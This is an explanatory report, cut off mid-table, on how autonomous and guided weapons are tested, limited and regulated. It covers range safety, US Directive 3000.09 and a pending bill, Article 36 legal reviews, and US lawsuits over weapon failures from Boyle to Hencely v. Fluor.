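Permitted risks can be too small to measure by testing. Keese and Barton report in *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis* that Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, long allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of a casualty among people not taking part in a hazardous test. Showing this by experiment would take about three million trials without a casualty, so safety staff have to calculate the risk from the ways a missile might fail and where it could then come down.

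The same calculation determines the hazard area, the sea and airspace that the range has to close. The area has to cover the missile's full reach, not just the planned shot. The exercise that destroyed Flight 1812 lacked that margin. A warning may not reach every ship, as happened with the *Jagvivek*, so staff also need to check the area by radar or patrol just before firing.

Inside the test area, staff can keep everything except the target out of the seeker's view. They can also set a search gate, which makes the seeker ignore anything too far from the target's expected position. An inert warhead reduces the harm from a hit, but the missile's body can still kill.

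A flight termination system can end the flight if the missile is about to leave the permitted area. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a range safety officer decides whether to end the flight and sends the command by radio. Older systems also monitor a continuous tone and may end the flight if the tone stops. American rules require the system's components to have 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence, the same standard that required 2,995 trials without a failure in the calculation above. Engineers can test a small component on a bench far more often than they can fire a missile.

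Radio links become unreliable beyond the horizon, typically 40 to 60 kilometres away. Newer systems therefore decide on board whether to end the flight, by comparing the missile's position with boundaries that staff load before launch. NASA and the US Space Force use them for space launches, but the other American services had not adopted them by late 2025. These systems check the missile's position but not its target, so they would not stop it from turning towards the wrong ship inside the boundaries.

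### A missile test with a support boat

Suppose that a navy fires an anti-ship missile at a barge, with a crewed support boat one kilometre to the side. The missile flies straight towards the barge at 280 metres per second. Its seeker switches on 10 kilometres away and can see 10 degrees to either side:

- view to each side at switch-on: 10 × tan 10° ≈ 1.8 km
- distance from the barge at which the boat leaves the view: 1 ÷ tan 10° ≈ 5.7 km
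- time with both in view: (10 − 5.7) ÷ 0.28 ≈ 15 seconds

For those 15 seconds, the seeker could lock on to either. Moving the boat three kilometres to the side would keep it out of view, unless the missile veered off course or the seeker could swivel.

A search gate that excludes everything more than 500 metres from the barge would exclude the boat only if the missile's navigation is accurate. If the navigation is off by 600 metres in the boat's direction, the gate covers the water from 100 to 1,100 metres to that side of the barge, so it excludes the barge and includes the boat.

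An abort rule sets in advance when the safety officer must end the flight, so nobody has to debate it while the missile is in the air. If the officer needs four seconds to notice a wrong turn and act, the missile flies another 1.1 kilometres, so the officer could stop an early turn towards the boat but not one in the last kilometre.

| Failure type | Danger to the boat | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Software labels the boat as the target | Keep the boat out of the seeker's view, or exclude it with a search gate |
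| Wrong lock-on | The seeker follows the boat's echo | The same two barriers, or an abort if the turn comes early enough |
| Unintended launch | The missile fires while the boat is still near the barge | Leave the launch circuit disconnected until the boat is clear |
| Miss | A fin jams and the missile lands near the boat | Keep the boat farther away; an inert warhead reduces the harm |
| Loss of control | The missile stops responding and flies off course | End the flight with a separate termination system |

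Sending the boat out of the hazard area before anyone connects the launch circuit would deal with most of these dangers. Iranian television reported that the *Konarak* was too close to a target when the missile hit the vessel.

The barriers also have to be independent of one another. If the search gate and the termination system both rely on satellite navigation, the same jamming could defeat both. A second way of measuring position would reduce that risk.

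### The argument that accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Scharre applies this argument to autonomous weapons and illustrates it with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then stuck open, and its warning light failed. All of this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed more than two hours to discover the open relief valve. Inspectors could have found each of these ordinary faults, but they would probably not have thought to test them in combination.

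*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that backup devices can themselves cause accidents, because they add parts that can interact and may make people feel protected enough to take more risks. For example, a flight termination system could destroy a healthy missile, so engineers allow it to arm only in certain phases of flight. Enemies also look for conditions that the testers overlooked.

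Even if accidents are unavoidable, strict safety programmes can make them much rarer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It then introduced a programme of closer checks on design, materials and construction, and by 2003 it had not lost any submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that every military using autonomous weapons could match this record.

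Militaries can also limit the harm from each unexpected failure. Scharre compares two weapons that home on radar transmitters. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, while the Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, and so has more chances to find a wrong target. Each can hit only one object, whereas a reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the same mistake until it ran out of missiles. One software fault could cause 100 wrong hits if 100 identical drones were launched at once, but no more than five if the military launched five first and checked the results.

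Limiting a weapon's use also reduces how much its tests need to show. If a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the wrong object each time it is used, the chance of at least one error is about 1% in ten uses and 63% in 1,000. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument about airliners. About 1,000 test flights cannot show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole lifetime, but they may justify flying a few aircraft for six months. If those flights go well, they provide evidence for flying a larger fleet.

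This approach depends on noticing failures, which is much easier with a crashed airliner than with a wrong hit behind enemy lines.

Human supervision is the least dependable of these limits. According to the UN institute's paper, automation can leave supervisors unsure what the machine is doing just when they need to intervene, as happened to the Patriot crews. Limits on area and flight time don't depend on anyone noticing a fault, but they can conflict with the weapon's purpose. A drone built to search a wide area for hours without a radio link cannot be restricted to a small area or a short flight, and a supervisor cannot stop it.

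## What official rules require before a weapon is fielded

Developers can skip most of these tests and limits unless a rule or contract requires them. The most detailed public rules are probably American. They bind the Pentagon's own offices, and companies follow them mainly as a condition of selling to the Pentagon.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the most recent update to January 2023. The directive was meant from the start to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Causes of such failures include human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy hacking, according to the 2012 text quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

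The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that it did not require a "human in the loop" either, and that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Yet a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing the area and hours of a drone's search, without approving each attack.

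The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets testing requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, then run realistic developmental and operational tests against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for unplanned behaviour and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that they can reprogram it quickly when it does something wrong.

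The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum error rate. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. Two programme offices could therefore both claim to comply while accepting false alarm rates that differ by a factor of ten.

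After the first operational test, the rules require engineers to check that each change has left the critical safety features intact and to look for new operating states. A drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning, and a table called the state transition matrix records how it can move from one to another. If an update lets a drone go from "link lost" to "attacking", the test director can order a new operational test of the whole weapon.

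This works well for a new mode but less well for retrained recognition software. A drone with a new neural network may have the same states as before and still confuse tractors with tanks more often. Testers would notice only if they treated rejecting tractors as a critical safety feature and measured it again.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, the officials must confirm that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that the testing is rigorous enough given the harm an unintended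 engagement could cause.

Several kinds of weapon need no such review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks by engaging objects, not people
- supervised weapons that defend drones in the same way
- weapons that act on equipment without lethal or physical force, such as jammers

Mines fall outside the directive altogether.

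Most of the American weapons in the earlier accidents would have been exempt from review by the senior officials. The Harpoon that hit the *Jagvivek* would count as semi-autonomous if the crew that fired it had chosen the target and followed the procedures for keeping other ships out of the seeker's view. Patriot and Phalanx would be exempt because they defend bases and ships under human supervision. The directive would still require tests of all three.

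The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense for incoming missiles, which have no crew and leave little time to respond. But because it depends on what the weapon is meant to shoot at, it gives the least protection when the weapon misidentifies its target. In 2003, Patriot killed airmen because it had classified two crewed aircraft as missiles.

The definition of fielding leaves another gap. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", so a prototype can take part in an exercise without the second approval, and without the first if formal development has not begun. Range safety rules still apply and matter more here than the senior review.

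The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The directive also states the duties to test the weapon and review its legality in sections separate from the senior review, so waiving that review should leave both duties in place.

The directive also covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school during the 2026 war with Iran that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Testing a missile's seeker could not have revealed that mistake.

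### How little is public

By 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed a senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that fell outside the exemptions. Programme offices may have designed their weapons to fit an exemption, or avoided ideas that would need three senior signatures. Without the list of proposals, outsiders cannot tell whether the review requirement had discouraged risky designs or had not applied to any of them.

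The 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group to advise programme offices. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the revision clarified the policy more than it changed it. Under the revision, acquisition officials must also require a written record whenever a programme claims an exemption. Those records would show how offices interpret the rules, but the Pentagon does not routinely publish them. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

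GAO, the congressional auditor, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that some projects were at an early stage and that the guidelines are a memo, not binding rules. The sample is also too small to represent all of the Pentagon's AI projects.

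However, Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. By April 2026, 29 of that plan's 64 tasks were unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The department had aimed to finish 76% of them by the end of fiscal year 2025 and had finished about 55%. It also had no measure of whether the completed tasks made its AI more reliable.

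### Fewer testers and a new deadline

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's operational test office, is responsible for much of the checking. The director approves the test plans of major programmes and decides how much retesting a change needs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, saying some of its work was redundant. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's budget request in 2026 proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

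The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so a smaller office may not reduce the number of tests. But it has fewer people to challenge a service's own conclusions, as the office did in 1985 over the Sergeant York gun.

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of it. It told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test rigorously. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum also called for a national security test range for AI, if Congress funds it.

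The deadline for revising the directive was September 3, but no revised version appears to have been public by early December. The 2023 text is therefore still the latest public version, and it is unknown what a new one would require on testing. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

Plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command have moved faster. Hegseth announced the command in September to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for it to begin operating. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

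### A developer's own limit

Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit than the Pentagon's. Its terms of use barred the military from using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. NSPM-11 later required agencies to use contracts or other means to prevent suppliers from disabling or restricting AI systems the military depends on. The law firm Crowell (2026) reads it as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use of their products. Anthropic's limit also did not stop people from using Claude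 to help choose targets, and NOTUS reports that Claude was used in the first day of attacks on Iran. A developer often knows best where its software fails, but a limit in its terms of use works only while the customer cannot easily replace the supplier.

### Speed and shorter tests

In January 2026, Hegseth argued that military AI was a race and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its makers intend. NSPM-11 adds that rivals are fielding autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. Delay can also lead to the deaths of soldiers whom a new weapon would have protected, or civilians whom a more precise one would have spared. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

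Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases (Gallego, 2026). Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to US forces, which gives an enemy a reason to cause such an accident deliberately. For example, an enemy could place a decoy beside a village to draw an attack from a hastily tested drone. Gallego asked Hegseth to answer questions by June 26, including whether the Pentagon had studied this risk. He had received no answers when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

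Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. That trust is easier to justify for failures that soldiers notice, such as a drone that crashes on launch. Patriot's crews relied on their weapon even though operational tests had shown that it misclassified objects.

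Much of the disagreement depends on what the Pentagon cuts. Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years", which a programme office could shorten without dropping any trials. Similarly, a December 2025 GAO study recommended changes to test policy partly to get weapons to troops sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

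More ranges, better simulators and earlier access to prototypes would therefore help both sides. The cuts to the test office are harder to defend on these grounds, because a test plan can wait longer for approval when there are fewer people to read it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has also revised the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Those weapons have to tell hostile drones from friendly ones, which the soldiers near El Paso failed to do with a laser in February.

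### The Coons and Reed bill

Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on June 8, 2026, that would put much of the directive into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer revoke those parts alone. Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee included most of the bill's text in its draft of the annual defence act. The full Senate and the House of Representatives still had to approve the draft.

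Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, keep most of the directive's tests but change the reviews:

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons and Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development, by three officials | Before prototyping or formal development, by one under secretary |
| Second review | Before fielding, by three officials | Before fielding, by the same under secretary, who consults the vice chairman |
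| Expiry | None, unless the weapon changes substantially | Three years |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and vehicles, or drones | Any supervised weapon that engages objects to stop a fast or massed attack |
| Waiver | Senior review, for urgent military need | Updated legal review, for a conflict or compelling national interest |

The bill's earlier first review would cover prototypes that the directive leaves out. The three-year limit would force officials to review old approvals again, but a developer who updates a drone's software every two weeks would release about 78 versions in that time. The bill treats a "substantially similar" variant as already approved, so whether a new version needs its own approval would depend on how officials judge similarity, though the bill separately requires new tests after changes.

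The bill's exemption for defensive weapons would be broader than the directive's. Exempt weapons fall outside the bill's general policy, and the test director's duties apply only to systems the policy covers, so a weapon like Patriot would be exempt from the bill's testing requirements as well as its reviews. The directive's testing rules could still apply, but a future secretary could remove them.

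The bill would make the test director responsible for ensuring that every system it covers works in realistic conditions, however small the programme. If it covered all 300 or so AI projects, an office of 46 people would have more than six projects per person, on top of the ships, aircraft and missiles it already has to assess.

The committee's draft includes another useful measure, a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records could have settled whether Patriot fired automatically at the F/A-18 in 2003. To calculate an error rate, officials would also have to record how often units used each weapon without trouble.

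### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty therefore begins well before fielding. The article places no duty on companies, although they usually hold the data that a state needs for its review.

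More than 170 states, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom, are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policy instead. For weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding. Some lawyers argue that every state must carry out such reviews, because it could not otherwise be sure that it uses only lawful weapons.

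Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends largely on test results. Suppose a drone mistakes 1% of lorries for tanks. On average, it would wrongly attack 0.1 lorries when searching a stretch of desert with 10 of them, and 10 when searching a town with 1,000. A lawyer might approve the drone for the desert and forbid its use in the town.

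The lawyer reviewing the weapon needs false alarm rates for each kind of civilian object, broken down by background, weather and viewing angle, and the number of trials behind each rate. The review should also cover what the drone does when it loses its radio link, and how large an area it can search before its operator has to check the information again. An overall accuracy figure of 99% would leave out almost all of this. The law sets no permitted error rate, so two careful lawyers could look at the same data and disagree.

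Software that learns makes the legal review harder because a lawyer can assess only the version that the engineers tested. If the developer retrains the software and releases a new version, the state can at least repeat the tests and the review. The American directive requires a legal review when a service modifies a weapon, though officials still have to decide which updates count as modifications. A drone that kept learning during a war would have no fixed version to review. The simplest solution is to freeze the software before fielding, but the weapon would then adapt more slowly to new camouflage. A state could also approve a range of changes in advance, but it would need tests showing that the software stayed within that range.

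Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and states rarely do, partly because the test data would help an enemy. Russia had a duty to review the V2U and the Molniya, and Ukraine had a duty to review the quadcopters it reportedly sent out near Bakhmut. Neither has published a review of these weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review took place or whether lawyers saw any test results.

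### Britain's rules

Britain relies on broader rules that cover all military uses of AI. The current British standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, which quotes a Ministry of Defence publication from November 2024. The ministry's wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. It rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement. As written, the policy is stricter than the American directive, which lets senior officials approve any lawful design that meets its standards.

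The difference between the British and American rules may be small in practice. Britain does not require a person to approve every shot, and human involvement can include setting a weapon's limits before launch. Both countries' rules also use the word "appropriate," which is open to interpretation. A drone that searches a small area for half an hour might satisfy both.

Military lawyers carry out the reviews that Article 36 requires of Britain, but the Ministry of Defence does not normally publish the results. The Pentagon's directive at least lists what officials must check before they approve a weapon. An outsider would have to compare the designs each country had rejected to find out which is stricter, but neither publishes a list of them.

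## Court records: lawsuits, fraud claims and prosecutions

When a weapon causes harm despite official review before its use, a lawsuit can, in principle, force the developer to hand over its test records. Families and survivors sued in American courts after American missiles mistakenly hit an airliner, a Marine Corps vehicle, a Navy jet and a Turkish warship. Judges ended all four suits before a trial could establish what had gone wrong.

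### Boyle and the government contractor defence

On April 27, 1983, a US Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, partly because the escape hatch opened outwards, which made it useless under water. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

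The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) set out the government contractor defence, by five votes to four. A manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design fault in military equipment if:

1. the government approved a reasonably detailed specification for the design;
2. the product matched that specification; and
3. the manufacturer told officials about any dangers that it knew of and they did not.

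The justices sent the case back because the appeals court might have decided for itself whether Sikorsky met the conditions, which was a question for the jury.

The defence rests on a limit to the government's own liability. People can sue the United States for negligence, but not over decisions that the law leaves to officials' discretion. Choosing a military design is one of those decisions, because it can mean giving up some safety for combat effectiveness. If families could sue the manufacturer over the same choice, the manufacturer would raise its prices and the government would end up paying. The first two conditions therefore limit the defence to features that an official actually considered. Without the duty to warn, a manufacturer would have a reason to keep quiet about a danger, because it might lose the contract by disclosing it.

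The justices gave examples of cases the defence does not cover. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has shown no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can deliver that capacity and still obey a state law that requires a safety feature. But the defence does apply to suits by civilians, and the court gave the example of someone who sues the maker of a fighter aircraft over its engine noise.

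The defence covers design faults more readily than manufacturing faults because its second condition requires the weapon to match the approved drawings. If the design gives every missile of a type the same weak seeker, the one that killed somebody still matches them. But if a worker soldered one seeker badly, that missile departs from the drawings in a way no official chose.

None of these rulings decides how this applies to target recognition software, so what follows is inference. A programme office might specify a detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate and leave the neural network to the developer. That resembles the air conditioner example, so a suit over a network that had learned to recognise grass instead of tanks might survive. The developer would reply that officials had also approved the training images and the test results. That reply would be weaker if the developer had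 since retrained the network, because it would have to show that the new version still conformed to what the officials approved.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for negligence. They also sued several companies involved in building Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system, alleging that design faults caused the misidentification.

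The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Congress has kept the government immune from suits over the "combatant activities" of its forces in time of war, and the judges held that the immunity covers undeclared wars. They thought fear of lawsuits should not make commanders hesitate in battle. They also saw little sense in compensating the victims of negligence when the deliberate violence of war harms so many other innocent people.

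Private companies do not share that immunity, but the judges still dismissed the claim against them, reasoning that in wartime nobody owes a duty of care to people against whom the military directs authorised force. This protection was much broader than Boyle's, because the companies did not have to show that the Navy had approved the design or that they had warned it about any dangers.

The court never decided whether Aegis was faulty. It held that the government was immune "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". The Navy's investigation had pointed to crew error, because the system's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while sailors reported that it was descending. A trial could have examined whether the displays made that mistake more likely.

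The families received money by another route. The president had offered them ex gratia payments for humanitarian reasons, according to *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, a legal opinion written for the US government. Iran had also brought a case against the United States. The International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1996) records that the two states ended it by agreement on February 22, 1996.

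The settlement text filed with the International Court of Justice sets aside $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 each. This is somewhat more than the $200,000 that Ukraine later paid for each victim of Flight 1812. The money was part of a $131.8 million package that also settled other claims (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996). The State Department said none of it would go to the Iranian government, according to Briscoe in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*.

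### The Maverick that hit a marine vehicle

The Aegis ruling concerned passengers on an Iranian aircraft. Within a year, a trial judge in California applied its reasoning to American marines.

On January 29, 1991, during the Gulf War, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired a Maverick missile that struck a Marine Corps vehicle near the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The strike killed six marines according to the court, or seven according to the Los Angeles Times' *Marine Widow's Retreat to Disillusionment* (1994). Their families sued the missile's manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft. They tried to keep their case outside the Boyle defence by alleging that a manufacturing fault had made the missile turn away from its intended target.

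The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993) dismissed the suit on three grounds, any one of which would have been enough:

- Federal law overrides state liability law for advanced weapons with no civilian counterpart, and for any weapon that fails in combat. The judge applied this to manufacturing faults as well as design faults.
- The government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. The families could not prove their case without secret information about the missile, and Hughes could not answer it.
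- To blame the manufacturer, the families had to rule out other causes, such as the pilot's orders. The Constitution leaves such military decisions to the president and Congress, so courts treat them as "political questions" that they should not decide.

The judge went further than several other courts on the first ground. The ruling cites a 1990 appeals decision that a contractor has no defence if it "mismanufactures military equipment".

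Some of the judge's reasoning is weak. The judge wrote that a missile cannot be field-tested because it destroys itself. That is true of each missile, but a military can fire a sample from each production batch to find faults that the others share. The judge also feared that the threat of lawsuits would slow wartime production, yet conceded in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, manufacturers had made all the equipment used in the Gulf War in peacetime.

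A Maverick missile could hit the wrong vehicle because its seeker was faulty, because the seeker worked but locked on to the wrong vehicle, or because the pilot aimed at the wrong one. Investigators would need the missile's design data and the pilot's account to determine which happened. The judge noted that the families had no evidence against Hughes, but the court dismissed the case before they could obtain any from the company.

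### The Patriot suit

The widow of Nathan White, a Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile over Iraq in 2003, brought the suit that came closest to a trial about target recognition. She sued the manufacturer, Raytheon, alleging that it knew before the war that the system often mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

In December 2007 the judge refused to treat the case as a political question, and the two sides began exchanging evidence. In September 2008 the secretary of the Army invoked the state secrets privilege over Patriot's identification software and the battery's firing rules. Raytheon responded to the allegations by saying that the Army had known about the system's limits in identifying targets and had accepted them when it sent Patriot to war, according to *White v. Raytheon Company* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2008). Raytheon needed the secret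 specifications to prove this.

The judge read a classified statement from the secretary and dismissed the lawsuit. The judge accepted that the family could have made an initial case from public information, but found that Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

A manufacturer normally has to prove all three of Boyle's conditions, but because of secrecy Raytheon got the full benefit of the defence without proving any of them. The opposite outcome would also have been unfair, since a jury that never saw the specifications might have blamed the company for a risk the Army had knowingly accepted. A closed hearing before people with security clearance might avoid both results, but the judge saw no practical way for Raytheon to present its defence.

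Some new information about the shootdown still came out. According to documents cited by Raytheon, a radar aircraft was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly, and the Patriot crew could have ordered the missile to destroy itself in flight. The documents also raise the possibility that White's identification transponder was off. Raytheon says the tactical director decided to launch. This fits the account that an operator approved the shot better than it fits Hawley's account of an automatic launch, but Raytheon had an interest in blaming the operators.

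Secrecy has also protected the makers of weapons that failed to fire. Circuit Judge Winter's ruling upheld the dismissal of a suit over a missile defence system that had allegedly failed to protect a US Navy frigate.

### The missiles that hit the Muavenet

The fourth case arose from a NATO exercise off Turkey, so war does not explain its result. On the night of October 1, 1992, officers on the American aircraft carrier *Saratoga* woke the crew of its Sea Sparrow missile system for a simulated attack without telling everyone that it was a drill.

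During the drill, an operator gave the order "arm and tune". The sailors at the consoles took this to mean they should prepare the missiles for real firing, but the officers in charge did not realise this. The carrier launched two live missiles, and both hit the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet*, killing five people. The launch was unintended, and nothing suggests that the missiles' seekers malfunctioned.

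About 300 Turkish sailors and relatives sued the United States. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the suit as a political question in *Aktepe v. United States* (1997). The judges said they had no standard for how a reasonable military would run a training drill. They would also have had to decide whether realistic training justified leaving part of the crew uninformed.

That fairly describes the decision to surprise the crew, which traded safety for realism. It fits the confusion over "arm and tune" less well, because a standard phrase for a live launch would not make training less realistic. The judges answered that they would still have to say whether a sailor should question an apparent order to fire, and that ruling on that could undermine discipline.

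In the Flight 655 case, the Ninth Circuit had held instead that courts can judge claims for damages over military operations, even in combat, but it dismissed the families' claim because the government was immune. The Turkish sailors' claim might therefore have got further in California than in Florida, although a court could still have dismissed it because of other immunities.

The Navy imposed administrative punishments on the *Saratoga*'s captain and seven other members of its crew, and the United States gave Turkey a frigate.

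### Hencely v. Fluor

Lower courts built on these foundations to create a broad rule often called battlefield preemption. It barred state-law suits against contractors who worked under military command in a war zone, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on April 22, 2026.

The case concerned a suicide bombing and did not involve a weapon system. In 2016 an Afghan employee of a subcontractor to Fluor, an American company, built a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield, a US base in Afghanistan. The military required contractors to hire Afghans and had cleared the man for work, although it knew of his past links to the Taliban. Fluor was supposed to supervise him. An Army investigation found that the company had let him take tools he did not need and had lost track of him for nearly an hour on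 the day of the attack. The explosion killed five people and permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted the bomber.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the suit challenges. Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions, so letting Hencely sue would not interfere with any military decision. Thomas compared the contract to the air conditioner example in Boyle, because the Army had asked for a result and had never told Fluor to leave the man unsupervised. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding Fluor liable.

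Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Alito argued that the Constitution gives power over war to the federal government alone, so state law does not apply. He also warned that Fluor would try to blame the Army for clearing a former Taliban member, and a jury would then have to judge a strategic decision. He said commanders might have to give evidence, and future contractors might weigh an officer's orders against what a jury could say years later.

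The majority answered that Congress can protect contractors by statute if it wants to, as it has for those who carry out nuclear weapons tests. This is a good answer on who should make the rule, but a weaker one to the practical objection, because a trial over disobeyed instructions can easily turn into an argument about whether the instructions were sensible.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) says the question in the case was whether to extend *Boyle*. Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says courts must now look at the specific conduct instead of applying a blanket rule.

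The Fluor ruling's effect on weapon makers must again be inferred, because Fluor supplied services and the ruling mentions neither the Aegis nor the Maverick case. The argument in the Maverick case that combat bars even suits over manufacturing faults now looks weak, since the government does not order defective missiles. The Aegis ruling is more secure, because the Navy decided to fire and the court found that the companies owed the passengers no duty of care. The Fluor majority did not rely on state secrets, so the Patriot suit would probably end the same way today.

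### A range boat and three versions of the facts

Suppose the seeker in the earlier missile test locks on to the support boat, which has a hired civilian crew and is one kilometre from the target barge. The test takes place in peacetime, so arguments about combat do not apply. The result of a suit against the developer depends on what happened before the test.

| | Approved design | Departure from specification | Concealed test result |
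|---|---|---|---|
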